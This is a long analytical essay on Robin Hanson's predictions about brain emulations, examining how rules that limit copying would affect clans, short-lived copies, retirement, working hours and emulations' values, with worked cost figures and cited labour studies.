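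Hanson also argued that a clan is the best case for an organisation controlled by its members, because they are so alike. A commenter replied that their interests could diverge, for example when a clan needs to learn a new technology. The cheapest method might be to train one member, switch off the others and make new copies of the trained one. If members shared control equally, those who wanted to survive would vote against this. Likeness is a good reason to expect copies to agree about which technology to learn, but a weaker reason to expect them to agree about who should survive, since each may want to be the survivor.

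An equal allowance would reduce the temptation to undercut, because a copy could not legally work without a share of the running time. But it would also set copies against each other, since every hour one used would leave less for the others. If an hour of work brought in $9 more than it cost, they would have a strong reason to fight over the time. Hanson already thought in 1994 that some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

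Loyal clans could also cause problems for others. In an Overcoming Bias post about cooperation, Hanson argues that industrial economies had to weaken family clans because clans discouraged people from moving to new places and jobs and from treating outsiders fairly. He expects firms and cities of emulations to watch for the same favouritism and avoid relying heavily on any one clan. A clan might therefore have less influence than its size suggests, even with free copying. Under an equal allowance, a clan of ten would pose little risk to a large organisation.

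### How large does a clan have to be?

Hanson expects clans to take on jobs that individuals, families and companies do now. Some of these need only two copies and others need millions. He gives no minimum sizes, so the figures here are rough calculations from the invented prices used above.

Shared legal liability needs at least two copies. An emulation could commit fraud and then end before anyone caught it, so Hanson suggested in 2012 that courts might hold the remaining copies responsible, which would give them a reason to supervise one another. He had already suggested in 1994 that if the punishment was a fine, copies could insure themselves against one another's crimes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses a similar problem with artificial intelligence agents. These agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so a court has to establish which of them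 caused the harm before it can hold anyone accountable.

The remaining copies also have to be able to pay. An emulation working nonstop at human speed for $1.10 an hour has $876 a year left after hardware costs. Paying a $1 million fine would take the yearly surplus of more than 1,100 such copies. At $10 an hour, it would take the surplus of 13. Higher pay therefore makes much smaller clans useful as units of liability.

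Two copies are also enough for a clan to have a reputation with lenders. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse anybody whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or might lend to the whole clan. Spreading risk takes more members. If the incomes of 100 copies vary independently, their average varies only a tenth as much as one copy's income. But copies with the same training would all lose work if demand for their trade fell, so a large clan in a single trade could still be a risky borrower.

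Copies could give one another unusually good advice. An emulation could see how its own career might go by watching one older copy in the same job, but it would need many more copies to estimate the chance of an outcome. The Slate Star Codex *Book review* imagines an emulation of Elon Musk checking how often emulations of Taylor Swift accept when copies of him ask them out, and finding that 87.35 percent do. Estimating such a rate to within ten percentage points takes up to about 100 cases, and estimating it to within one point takes more than 4,000. Clans under an equal allowance could offer personal examples, but they would take a very long time to collect useful statistics.

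In *Help Me Imagine*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked readers to imagine a community of fifty to a few hundred people who work and socialise together, and to suppose that somebody made 100 exact copies of the whole group five years ago. Members could use statistics from the other groups to find out how many copies of their own marriage had survived and what the couples had fought about. They might also keep their lives similar to those of the other groups so that the comparisons stayed useful. But a wife who learned that most of her copies were angry with their husbands might become angry with hers.

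Copying a whole team also keeps friends together. If one friend has 1,000 copies and another has ten, most copies of the first lose their friend. Hanson expects teams that do common kinds of work to start together, end or retire together, and almost never break up. People who do rarer work would coordinate less.

An equal allowance would suit these teams in one respect, because every member could run the same number of copies. If each member had ten subjective years per calendar year, a team could run ten complete versions of itself at human speed. If each had 1.25, the team could run two versions only if both ran at about 60 percent of human speed.

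According to Hanson's chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), emulations would base their identity less on their personality and abilities and more on membership of a team. This makes sense if millions of others have the same abilities. A person with only one or a few copies could still take pride in an unusual talent.

The political predictions depend on very large clans. Hanson thought in 1994 that big families of copies would easily find somebody to represent them in a legislature. In a society of 10 billion emulations with a 1,000-seat assembly, a clan would need about 10 million members to fill a seat by itself. The leading clans could be that large if permits were sold. Under an equal allowance, one vote per clan would amount to one vote per original person, and politicians would have to win support from billions of clans.

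### Superorganisms

Copies might cooperate much more closely than Hanson expects. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some might regard being deleted as harmless if a near-identical copy carried on. Others might accept it the way a soldier accepts dying for a country.

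Such a group could delete and replace its members freely. It could use a fresh copy for every short task, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. It could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. It could also test a copy's loyalty thoroughly, run it briefly, and return to the saved version before its values changed.

Shulman uses low wages to explain how these groups would spread. When wages barely cover hardware costs, a slightly more productive group can bid up the price of computers until self-interested emulations cannot afford to run. But such a group could also crowd out others at high wages if running time is for sale. Suppose running an emulation costs $1 an hour before permits, most emulations earn $10 an hour, and members of a superorganism earn $20 because they do twice as much work. The members could pay up to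 $19 for an hour's permit, while the others could pay only $9. Under an equal allowance, the superorganism could not buy anyone else's running time, so it could not crowd out other clans however productive it became.

Rivalry between countries is a second route to superorganisms, and it does not require low wages. Shulman expects that if one country allowed them and grew much faster, others might have to follow or be overpowered. A country of superorganisms might also take greater risks in war. He imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-interested people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. An equal allowance would prevent this competition only if it applied everywhere.

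Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware, without being devoted to any group. He also pointed out that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies in different jobs would have to adapt to those jobs, and no one could merge what they had learned into a single mind. Returning all the copies to the same saved version would keep them loyal but erase much of that learning.

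This is a strong argument against a superorganism running a whole economy, where workers need to keep learning. It is weaker for police or inspectors, who might do a fixed task well enough and whose loyalty matters more. Shulman suggests that two states that distrust each other could monitor a treaty with joint teams that include copies loyal to each side. The teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and regularly resetting them to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home.

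Governments could use such teams to enforce a limit on copying, but an equal allowance would make them hard to staff. With one inspector for every 1,000 emulations, a population of 10 billion would need 10 million inspectors. If each person could run only 1.25 emulations at human speed, the government would have to recruit 8 million different people and could not rely on copies of a few whose loyalty it had tested. It could exempt inspectors from the allowance, but then their clans would be the only huge ones, and they would have police powers.

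## Would most emulations still be short-lived copies?

Hanson expects most emulations at any moment to be spurs, which are copies made for a short task. Spurs are cheap because they work without stopping to sleep or relax. A limit on the number of copies could forbid them, while a limit on how long copies run could leave people free to make them. Higher pay also matters, because people who can make a living without spurs are freer to object to them.

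### What a spur saves

An emulation that works 12 hours out of every 24 uses two hours of running time for each hour of work, and one that works eight hours uses three. A spur that starts rested and works until it ends uses only one, because the emulation it came from has already slept. These ratios match Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

The Slate Star Codex *Book review* gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day. The surgeon's employer saves a copy after a full night's sleep and starts it at the beginning of a shift. When the copy gets tired, it finishes the operation in progress and ends, and the employer starts the rested copy again. One night's sleep or one holiday can serve for any number of shifts.

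Fatigue also explains why many spurs would last about an hour. In a passage the reviewer quotes, Hanson writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent per minute of rest. An hour's work lowers performance by about 6 percent, which takes about six minutes of rest to recover. A spur can end before it needs that rest. This reason for short spurs depends on how brains tire, so it would hold at any wage.

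A spur's disadvantage is that nobody keeps what it learns. A commenter at Econlib asked why anyone would leave an emulated chef running after it had produced a recipe. Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Spurs therefore suit tasks whose results a worker can hand over. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a software developer who designs the main parts of a program and then splits into one copy for each part. Those copies can split again to write smaller pieces. Most of them end after testing, until a single developer remains, and most of the memory of writing the code is lost.

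Some spurs have purposes other than saving money. Hanson describes a "safe" that lets out only a single yes or no. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a secret formula without revealing it. Inside the safe, the inventor's spur explains the formula to the buyer's spur, which answers whether it is worth the price, and then both spurs end. If this takes an hour, it uses two hours of running time, which could have earned $20 at a wage of $10 an hour. That is a small expense for a valuable secret, so well-paid emulations would still want spurs like these. But these uses alone would probably not make spurs a majority.

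### The plumber's day

Every day, 1,000 copies of Hanson's plumber each work a two-hour job, for a total of 2,000 hours. Only one copy continues after its job, and it spends the other 22 hours on leisure and sleep. Work therefore takes up 98.9 percent of the total running time, or 99.3 percent if eight hours of sleep are excluded.

If *N* copies each work *h* hours and one of them carries on:

share of running time spent at work = *N* × *h* ÷ (*N* × *h* + 24 − *h*)

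The share is 8 percent for a plumber who makes no spurs and 48 percent for one who makes ten. If all copies run at the same speed, spurs account for most of the running time only if the plumber makes at least 14 a day.

This arrangement lets the plumber have plenty of leisure on very low wages. If hardware costs $1 an hour, the whole day costs $2,022, so the copies need to earn only about $1.01 per hour of work.

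The plumber's happy memories are weak evidence of what the other copies wanted. After 20 years, about 7.3 million copies have ended, and the remaining one remembers being the survivor every time.

### Which rules would allow spurs?

If a law let each person make only a few copies in a lifetime, people would stop making short-lived copies (spurs), because a copy that lasted an hour would count as much toward the limit as one that lasted a century. A limit on how many emulations can run at one time would stop the plumber from doing 1,000 jobs at once, but a hospital could still run rested copies of a surgeon one after another. If places were scarce, employers would have a strong reason to fill each one with a worker who was never tired.

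An equal allowance limits total running time, so it permits spurs. Ten copies that run for one hour each use the same ten hours as one copy that runs for ten. But every hour a spur uses leaves one hour less for the life the person will remember. With the earlier allowance of 1.25 subjective years per calendar year, a plumber who made 1,000 copies on each remembered day could live through only about five such days a year. At that rate, building up 20 years of memories would take more than 1,300 calendar years.

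Making a few spurs a day could still be attractive. An allowance of 1.25 years provides 30 hours of running time per calendar day. An emulation could use it all by running at 1.25 times human speed, with 15 hours of work and 15 hours off. Or it could run at human speed and make six one-hour spurs a day. If the spurs worked six hours in total and the emulation worked nine, they would still do 15 hours of work. At $10 an hour, income after hardware costs would be $120 a day either way. With spurs, the emulation would have 15 hours off out of every 24 it remembered, instead of 12, but it would not remember the six hours its spurs worked each day.

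High wages could increase the demand for spurs if well-paid people wanted more leisure. An hour of rest also costs more in lost earnings when wages are high, which is another reason to use a worker that needs none. But higher wages also make experience more valuable. A skill that raises output by 1 percent adds ten cents an hour at a wage of $10, but about a cent at $1.10. Higher pay therefore does not clearly favour a rested worker over an experienced one.

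Low wages make spurs hard to refuse. When hardware costs $1 an hour, a spur can work for just over $1 an hour, while an emulation that works half the time has to charge more than $2. If emulations can be copied freely, the spur gets the job. At a wage of $10, the half-time worker has, after paying for hardware, an average of $4 left for each hour it lives, and under an equal allowance nobody else can take its running time. Spurs would then be a convenience, and the prediction that most emulations are spurs would be weaker.

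Selling permits would preserve the incentive to use spurs. If hardware cost $1 an hour and a permit cost $9, an emulation that works half the time would have to earn $20 for each hour of work, while a spur, which works the whole time, would have to earn only $10. The prediction that most emulations would be short-lived copies would still hold, even with wages at ten times the cost of hardware.

An equal allowance would also need a rule about who gets a spur's pay. In the main test case, the emulation that does the work keeps what it earns, but a spur has no use for money after it ends. If it could leave its pay to the emulation that made it, people could get around the ban on charging their own copies by making spurs and inheriting from them. Otherwise, people would have little financial reason to make spurs.

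### Is ending a spur like forgetting?

Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's end as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as a death. In 1994, he compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. The person loses only the experiences since the last copy was made, about an hour's worth for a typical spur.

Comparing the end of a spur, or short-lived copy, to forgetting a party fits the emulation that carries on better than it fits the spur. A person who forgets a party was there and wakes up afterwards. No single emulation does both, because the spur does the task and then ends, while the other emulation carries on without having done it. An emulation that is willing, before copying, not to remember the next hour may find, as the spur, that it doesn't want to stop existing when the hour is over.

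A defender of Hanson's view could reply that the spur shares its whole past, except for that hour, with somebody who goes on living. This reply is reasonable for an hour-long task but weaker for a copy of the software developer that spends a year on one part of a program, because that copy might have made friends and changed its mind about important things.

Hanson's prediction does not require most people to find the comparison convincing. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a copy that might earn a great deal but will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make such a copy because they dislike the prospect of dying that way. Others would accept, and Hanson expects competition to favour them. The Slate Star Codex reviewer also thinks it hardly matters whether those who accept are right, since some emulations will think this way, and they will be the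 ones who volunteer.

Under an equal allowance, a person who refuses to make spurs has as much running time as one who makes them every morning. Willing people therefore cannot crowd out the rest, and everyone's attitudes affect how common spurs are. Emulations would start with the attitudes of whoever chose to be scanned, who might already be unusually relaxed about copying, especially if scanning destroyed the original brain. Making spurs might reassure them further, because they would remember only the times when they were the copy that continued. But nobody knows how many would agree to make spurs, and people with comfortable incomes could refuse without losing their livelihood.

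Well-paid spurs would also have more reason to change their minds about ending. After an hour's work at $1.10, a spur has earned enough above its own costs to run for another six minutes, while at $10 it could run for nine more hours. An emulation that made spurs might want a contract requiring them to end on time. Hanson expects emulations to usually have a right to suicide, but courts might be reluctant to make suicide a duty.

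Retiring spurs to a slow speed would avoid ending them, but it would quickly use up an equal allowance. Suppose an emulation makes one spur a day and retires each to a thousandth of human speed. After 20 years, its about 7,300 retired spurs would together use as much running time as seven emulations at human speed. An allowance of 1.25 years would run out in less than four years, even if the emulation used none of it for itself. Pausing the spurs instead would use no running time, but pausing a spur that nobody ever intends to restart may be little better than ending it.

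### Peak age and inflexible minds

An emulation that does not end after a short task could work much longer than a human. Employers can choose a copy's starting age, so most workers in Hanson's scenario are near their peak. The best age depends on the job. In figures that the Slate Star Codex reviewer quotes from the book, painters who work by experimenting do their best work at about 46 to 52, and those who start from a clear concept at about 24 to 34.

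People may also peak later than employers assume. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Why More Companies Are Recognizing the Benefits of Keeping Older Employees* supports this with a 2025 study of 16 cognitive, emotional and personality traits. An emulation could keep gaining experience without its body ageing, so the lower end of Hanson's range of 50 to a few hundred subjective years is plausible. The upper end is a guess, because no human mind has run for that long.

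Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible with experience. In 1994, he thought emulations might go crazy in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. Higher wages would not prevent this. Inflexibility might become a problem sooner in the main test case, because the economy would change more during a career than in Hanson's scenario.

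An inflexible mind might still do useful work, but in Hanson's scenario it has to retire because younger emulations do the work better. How soon it has to retire depends on wages. At a wage multiple of 1.1, an emulation that works all the time can no longer pay for its hardware once its productivity falls by more than about 9 percent, compared with 80 percent at a multiple of 5.

Under an equal allowance, an emulation can be replaced only by a younger copy of the same person. Suppose a 300-year-old emulation earns $6 an hour, and a copy saved at age 60 would earn $10. The clan loses $4 for every hour the older one works. But the saved copy is not running and cannot ask to take over, so the older emulation would probably keep working unless a law or contract required it to stop. Careers could then last longer than Hanson expects, and many workers would be well past their peak. If permits were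 sold, the younger copy could pay up to $9 for an hour of running time and the older one only $5, so the older one would soon have to retire.

### Paying for retirement

Well-paid emulations could afford to retire without slowing down. Suppose an emulation has a career of 100 subjective years and wants another 100 years of retirement at the same speed. If hardware prices stay the same and savings earn no interest, its earnings would go to the following:

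| | Wage multiple 1.1, works all the time | Wage multiple 5, works all the time | Wage multiple 5, works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware during the career | 91% | 20% | 40% |
| Hardware during retirement | 91% | 20% | 40% |
| Left over | Short by 82% | 60% | 20% |

At a multiple of 1.1, a century of continuous work pays for only ten years of retirement at full speed. Hanson therefore expects emulations to retire to a much slower speed, at which the world would seem to them to move faster. In the 2012 talk, he suggests a thousandth of their working speed.

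The Slate Star Codex reviewer gives an example in which running at full speed costs $100 a year and a retiree has $10 in savings. At a thousandth of that speed, hardware costs ten cents a year, which a 1 percent return on the savings would cover indefinitely. If full speed is human speed, the retiree would experience about one week every 20 calendar years.

The reviewer also describes thousands of copies pooling their savings, after which one copy chosen at random survives and the rest disappear. With the same figures, 1,000 copies would have $10,000, and a 1 percent return would pay to keep the survivor running at full speed. An emulation that worked all the time at a wage multiple of 5 could save $10,000 alone in 25 years, even without interest. At a multiple of 1.1, it would need 1,000 years. High wages would therefore remove the financial reason for such a lottery.

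Slow retirement has another disadvantage, which Hanson acknowledges. A retiree's life may end when the society around it collapses, and a slow retiree experiences little subjective time before then. If the chance of collapse is 1 percent per calendar year, the average wait is about a century, which a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience as about five weeks. Emulations that could afford human speed would have good reason to choose it.

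However, an equal allowance restricts retirement regardless of savings. With 1.25 subjective years per calendar year, a retiree running at human speed leaves only a quarter of a year for a working copy. At a wage of $10 an hour, each hour of retirement costs $1 for hardware and gives up $9 that a working copy could have earned. Because nobody may sell running time, even a person with enough savings to retire for centuries would have to choose between a full-speed retirement and a fresh copy's career.

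## Would emulations still work most of the time and think like farmers?

An emulation pays for its hardware even while it sleeps, reads or visits a friend, so its wage determines how much time off it can afford. Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. He also expects them to hold many of the values of subsistence farmers, partly because they would be about as poor. Higher wages would let emulations work far less, but they might not choose to, and employers might not copy the ones who did.

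A 12-hour day with no days off adds up to 4,380 hours a year. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average worker worldwide worked about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 and works about 2,100 now. Emulations would be less busy than this comparison suggests, because they wouldn't cook, clean or commute. After eight hours of sleep, they would have four hours a day to themselves.

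### How many hours does the budget require?

An emulation has to pay for 24 hours of hardware in each subjective day, so:

minimum hours of work per day = 24 ÷ wage multiple

The minimum workday is 12 hours at a wage multiple of 2, six hours at 4, and 2.4 hours at 10. At 1.1 it is almost 22 hours, which does not leave enough time for sleep. An emulation that sleeps eight hours and works the other 16 needs a multiple of at least 1.5, so only spurs could live on less.

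If wages were about four times subsistence, the top of Hanson's range, an emulation could support itself by working six hours a day. Low wages alone therefore do not require a 12-hour day. Hanson also relies on competition to select people who are willing to work that much.

### Competition between hard workers

When copying is free, the hours people will work help to set the wage. Suppose three accountants are equally good, but one wants to work eight hours a day, another 12 and the third 16. If hardware costs $1 an hour around the clock, their copies must charge at least $3, $2 and $1.50 for each hour of work to cover it. Clients hire copies of the third accountant, and the wage falls towards $1.50. The other two then have to work longer or leave the trade.

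Competition would lengthen the working day only until fatigue reduced the total work done in a day. An emulation that worked 12 hours instead of 16 would finish more work per day if it got more than a third more done each hour, and it could then charge less for that work. So competition would preserve rest that raised daily output, but not leisure that was merely enjoyable. The 12-hour figure is therefore partly a guess about how much rest a mind needs to work well.

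Even the best worker in the world could take little extra leisure. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson assumes a ten-hour working day with breaks of just over six minutes an hour. If the best clan is about 3 percent more productive than the runner-up, each member can take about 20 more minutes off per day without losing its job. Hanson also tries a gap of 10 percent, which is roughly how much richer each of the world's five richest people has been than the next, and this gives each member an extra hour off per day.

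Emulations selected this way might not mind long hours, and Hanson expects most of them to love their jobs. Some would remember an easier life than most of their copies had, like the plumber whose spurs do nearly all the work.

### Why higher pay might not shorten the day

Higher pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. Better-paid workers can afford more of everything, including time off, so they may work less. Economists call this the income effect. But each hour off also costs them more in lost pay, which gives them a reason to work more, called the substitution effect.

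A footnote to Hanson's 1994 essay sketches a simple model in which the two effects cancel out. People value consumption and leisure together:

satisfaction = consumption^*k* × leisure^(1 − *k*)

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a person cares about consumption. Someone who lives entirely on wages does best by working a fraction *k* of the time, whatever the wage. If *k* is one-third, they do best by working eight hours out of 24, whether the wage is $10 an hour or $1,000.

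Hanson used the model to explain why leisure had changed little over a few centuries while wealth grew enormously. It also fits the ample leisure of slave owners, whose income did not depend on their own work. He therefore expected that people would still spend much of their time working if they became far richer but had no machines as able as themselves.

The effects no longer cancel out if people have to pay for hardware before they can consume anything. Hanson's footnote does not include this cost, but adding it to the model gives:

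hours worked per day = 24 × (*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ wage multiple)

The table applies this to somebody who would work eight hours a day if hardware were free.

| Wage multiple | Minimum hours per day | Hours chosen in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 8.2 |

At a multiple of 4, this person chooses Hanson's 12-hour day without being a workaholic, because the extra hours pay for things other than hardware. Raising the multiple to 10 shortens the day by only 2.4 hours. Someone less keen to work, who would work 35 hours a week if hardware were free, would work just under ten hours a day at a multiple of 4 and about seven hours at a multiple of 10.

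### What people have done as they grew richer

In *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017) used household surveys to compare working hours in rich and poor countries. They focused on 49 countries whose surveys ran all year and asked people how long they had actually worked in the previous week. Adults, including those without jobs, worked an average of 28.5 hours a week in low-income countries and 19.0 in high-income ones.

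About three-quarters of that gap came from differences in how many people worked at all. Older people account for some of it, and the economists think pensions are an important reason. Most emulations would have to work to stay running, so the hours of people with jobs are a better guide to how much emulations would work. People with jobs averaged 38.4 hours a week in the low-income countries and 35.0 in the high-income ones. Workers in the high-income countries produced 16.5 times as much per hour but worked only 9 percent fewer hours.

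Individual wages show a similar pattern. Across 46 of the countries, workers with twice the hourly wage worked about 7 percent fewer hours. But in the richest countries, better-paid people worked more hours.

Bick and colleagues suggest that people respond most strongly to income when they are close to subsistence. In their model, everyone must first buy a minimum amount of consumption, which has much the same effect as an emulation's hardware bill. Near that minimum, the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect, and the difference fades as people get richer. They put the minimum at $892 a year, which an American earning $20 an hour makes in about 45 hours, and people in rich countries keep working after they have covered the essentials.

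Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hours is due to income. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos used a model to compare the effects of income and taxes, and concluded that income mattered more. Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez gathered surveys from 160 countries for *Global Working Hours* and found only a weak link between hours and economic development. Their averages, reported in NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), were 23 hours a week per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. Their figure for poor countries may be more reliable than that of Bick and colleagues, whose main sample included only 11 such countries.

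In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) report that Americans in their prime working years averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900, almost exactly the same as today. Men now work fewer hours, but more women have paid jobs. Gethin and Saez attribute shorter hours in rich countries mainly to labour regulation and formal contracts. According to the NBER, people work about 20 percent fewer hours in countries with the strictest workplace rules than in countries with none.

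The long-run evidence also suggests that politics affects working hours. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that output per hour has risen 24-fold since 1800, while hours per worker have fallen by about a third. On average, a 1 percent rise in productivity went with a 0.15 percent fall in hours. But most of the fall came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were gaining power, so the researchers call their estimate a "political" elasticity.

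If emulations responded the same way, raising the wage multiple from 2 to 10 would shorten a 12-hour day to about 9.4 hours, close to the 9.6 hours that the person in the table would choose. This is only a rough guide, because it applies two centuries of human history to very different workers.

### What lottery winners do

Countries differ in many ways besides income, so it is hard to isolate the income effect by comparing them. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) isolated it by studying lottery winners, whose wages do not change when they win. They used the tax records of 90,731 working-age Americans who had won at least $30,000, and compared each year's winners with people who won later.

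Earnings were steady before the win and dropped soon after it. On average, winners earned about $3,800 less per year from work, a fall of roughly 11 percent. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less from work. Households that already had high incomes cut back more than poor ones.

These results apply most directly to an emulation that owns permits or investments, since it receives that income whether or not it works. Suppose it can earn $10 an hour and receives an extra $40 a day in permit rent. If it responded as the lottery winners did, it would earn $20 less a day by working two fewer hours. A higher wage should have a smaller effect, because each hour off would also mean giving up more pay. Golosov and colleagues also note that studies of Swedish and Dutch lottery winners found noticeably smaller responses, so the American figure may not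 hold for people in general.

### Would a restriction still favour workaholics?

If permits for running time are sold, an emulation that works 16 hours a day can pay more for them than one that works eight, because the most an emulation can pay for an hour's permit is its average earnings per hour of running time, minus the cost of hardware. If every emulation gets an equal allowance instead, those that work shorter days can't lose running time to those that work longer ones.

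| Hours worked per day | Lowest possible wage under free copying | Highest permit price the worker can pay at a wage of $10 | Left over per day under an equal allowance at a wage of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $3.00 | $2.33 | $56 |
| 12 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $96 |
| 16 | $1.50 | $5.67 | $136 |

If enough people were willing to work 16 hours a day, they would bid the permit price up to $5.67 an hour. Each hour of existence would then cost $6.67 including hardware, and an emulation earning $10 an hour would have to work 16 hours a day to afford to exist for all 24. Most workers would therefore have as little leisure under permits as under free copying.

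If employers chose whom to copy, selection could keep hours long even if total running time were fixed and copies kept their full $10 an hour. In 24 hours of running time, an employer might get 16 hours of work from one person but only eight from another. An employer that values work at more than $10 an hour will copy the first person, who does not want more leisure even though the copies could easily afford it.

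In the main test case, the low pay and most of the selection disappear. An emulation would need to work only 2.4 hours a day, and a taste for leisure would not reduce the number of copies it could run. Evidence from humans suggests that most emulations would still work much more than the minimum, perhaps seven to ten hours a day. The prediction of a 12-hour day is less likely to hold under an equal allowance, but it still holds if permits are sold.

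### Why poor emulations might think like farmers

Hanson argues that humans lived as foragers for about two million years and evolved to find that life natural, including its sharing, group decisions, travel and free time. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and required people to stay in one place, do tedious work, respect property and obey superiors. Farming societies got them to do so through religion, ideas of honour and strong pressure to conform.

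Such pressure works best on people who cannot safely ignore it. A farmer might starve if the neighbours refused to help after a bad harvest, while a rich person can usually offend the neighbours without going hungry. Hanson thinks this is why people have drifted back towards forager values as industry has made them richer. They spend more on leisure and variety, choose their own way of life more freely, and care less about religion and rank.

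Hanson expects near-subsistence wages to reverse this drift, making emulations care more about honour and less about sharing and consensus. He expects their attitudes to sex, however, to stay more like those of foragers. Modern workplaces also depart from the pattern. Hanson observes that employees today accept more orders and ranking than most farmers would have, because their high incomes depend on it. People's values therefore seem to depend on what their way of life rewards as well as on how rich they are.

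The World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981, provides some support. Hanson cites an analysis of its results by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who mapped how values differ between countries. He says people in poor countries care more about conformity, security, religion, patriotism, hard work and authority, while those in rich countries care more about self-direction, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. Countries also differ in whether people emphasize achievement and small families or the wider community, but this difference does not follow wealth. Hanson gives the United States and Russia as contrasting examples.

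### Is poverty the cause?

Rich countries differ from poor ones in much besides income, including schooling, pensions and law. Any of these might change people's values, so comparing countries by income alone can mislead. For example, when Gethin and Saez accounted for schooling and pension coverage in their research on working hours, national income no longer predicted how many hours young and old people worked. The survey pattern is consistent with Hanson's theory, but does not establish that a fall in income would reverse the shift in values. Hanson does not claim that wealth is the main reason some individuals are more liberal than others.

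Foragers are a harder case for the theory. By Hanson's own account, they also lived near subsistence, yet they held the values he associates with wealth, so poverty alone cannot produce farmer values. Hanson can answer that poverty makes people easier to pressure, and that farming societies had a use for such pressure while foragers did not. Emulations would then become farmer-like only if their clans or employers gained from making them obedient and industrious. That seems likely in a very competitive economy, but it is a further assumption.

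Poor emulations might also have less to fear than poor farmers did, since they would live in comfort. If people keep farmer values because they fear hardship, low wages might affect emulations less than they affected the people in Hanson's historical examples.

An emulation would also start with the values of the person scanned. Someone who grew up in a rich country might keep that country's values through decades of low pay, especially if people form most of their values while young. Employers could still change the population's values quickly by copying people who already liked order and hard work.

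Some of Hanson's reasons for expecting this kind of selection do not involve poverty. He expects the most productive people to be more conscientious, more agreeable, and more often married and religious than average. If he is right, permits would favour the same people. But under an equal allowance, the emulated population would be about as religious and hard-working as the people who chose to be scanned.

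Age would have some effect under any of these rules. Most emulations would be subjectively old, and Hanson expects older minds to prefer peace to excitement and to be more trusting and conscientious. They would also be more open, which fits poorly with a return to farming-era conformity. In the main test case, emulations might therefore be somewhat calmer and more dutiful than people today, but there would be little reason to expect them to think like subsistence farmers.

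### Showing off

Hanson thinks foragers evolved to show off more in times of plenty, when they had enough to spare to attract allies who would help them later. He believes people still do this, often without realising it, and that it explains part of the growth in spending on education and medicine. The share of national output that Americans spend on education rose from 2 percent in 1900 to about 8 percent now, and the share they spend on medicine rose from 4 percent in 1930 to 18 percent.

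Hanson expects emulations to show off less because they would be poorer and would know one another better. Neither reason would apply under an equal allowance, because emulations would have money to spare and live mostly among strangers. Both would still apply if permits were sold, so the prediction would hold in that case.

Hanson suggests that clans might pay for a young member to do something impressive, which many older copies could then brag about. This kind of display would become less common under an equal allowance. If a polar expedition cost $1 million, each member would owe ten cents in a clan of 10 million, but $100,000 in a clan of ten.

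### Would well-paid emulations have more to choose from?

Hanson also predicts less product variety, simpler and more functional goods, and firms that care more about cost than novelty. One reason is that an emulation with ten cents left after each hour of work will usually buy the cheapest adequate version of a product, while one with $9 left can afford the version it likes best. Tastes would also differ more under an equal allowance, because there would be billions of clans instead of a thousand.

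But variety also depends on how many customers share the cost of each design. Suppose free copying produces a trillion emulations that each have ten cents an hour to spend on luxuries, and a restriction produces 10 billion that each have $9. Total luxury spending would be $100 billion an hour in the first case and $90 billion in the second. Designers earn $1.10 an hour in the first and $10 in the second, so the larger, poorer population could buy about ten times as much design work. Each finished virtual garden or piece of music could be copied for everybody at almost no cost.

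These figures assume that emulations spend all their spare money on new designs, though poor emulations might not. If copying were restricted, well-paid emulations would probably choose more varied and less practical things, but the figures still suggest that they might have fewer designs to choose from than a trillion poor emulations would.

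## What do tests of the book's claims show?

In the 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson sorted his predictions by how much a listener has to assume. Some assume only a large, rich future, which would have bigger organisations, more contracts, more specialised jobs, more genres of art and more inequality. Others assume robots, meaning factory-made machines that can do most human jobs and have minds that can be copied. The rest assume that those robots are emulations, which remember being human and still argue, gossip and fall in love.

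Low wages, very fast growth and the small number of suppliers for each kind of job all follow from copying the robots. Hanson called the fall in wages "a very robust prediction that only very draconian intervention globally could stop".

A rule that limits copying could therefore undo all three. But the grouping cannot show which predictions about emulations need low wages, because wages fall before emulations are introduced into the argument. Hanson's prediction about great fortunes does not need low wages. He expected the richest person to own about 3 percent of the world's wealth, compared with 0.02 percent in 2012, because emulations can live indefinitely and their fortunes need not break up at death, a reason that applies at any wage.

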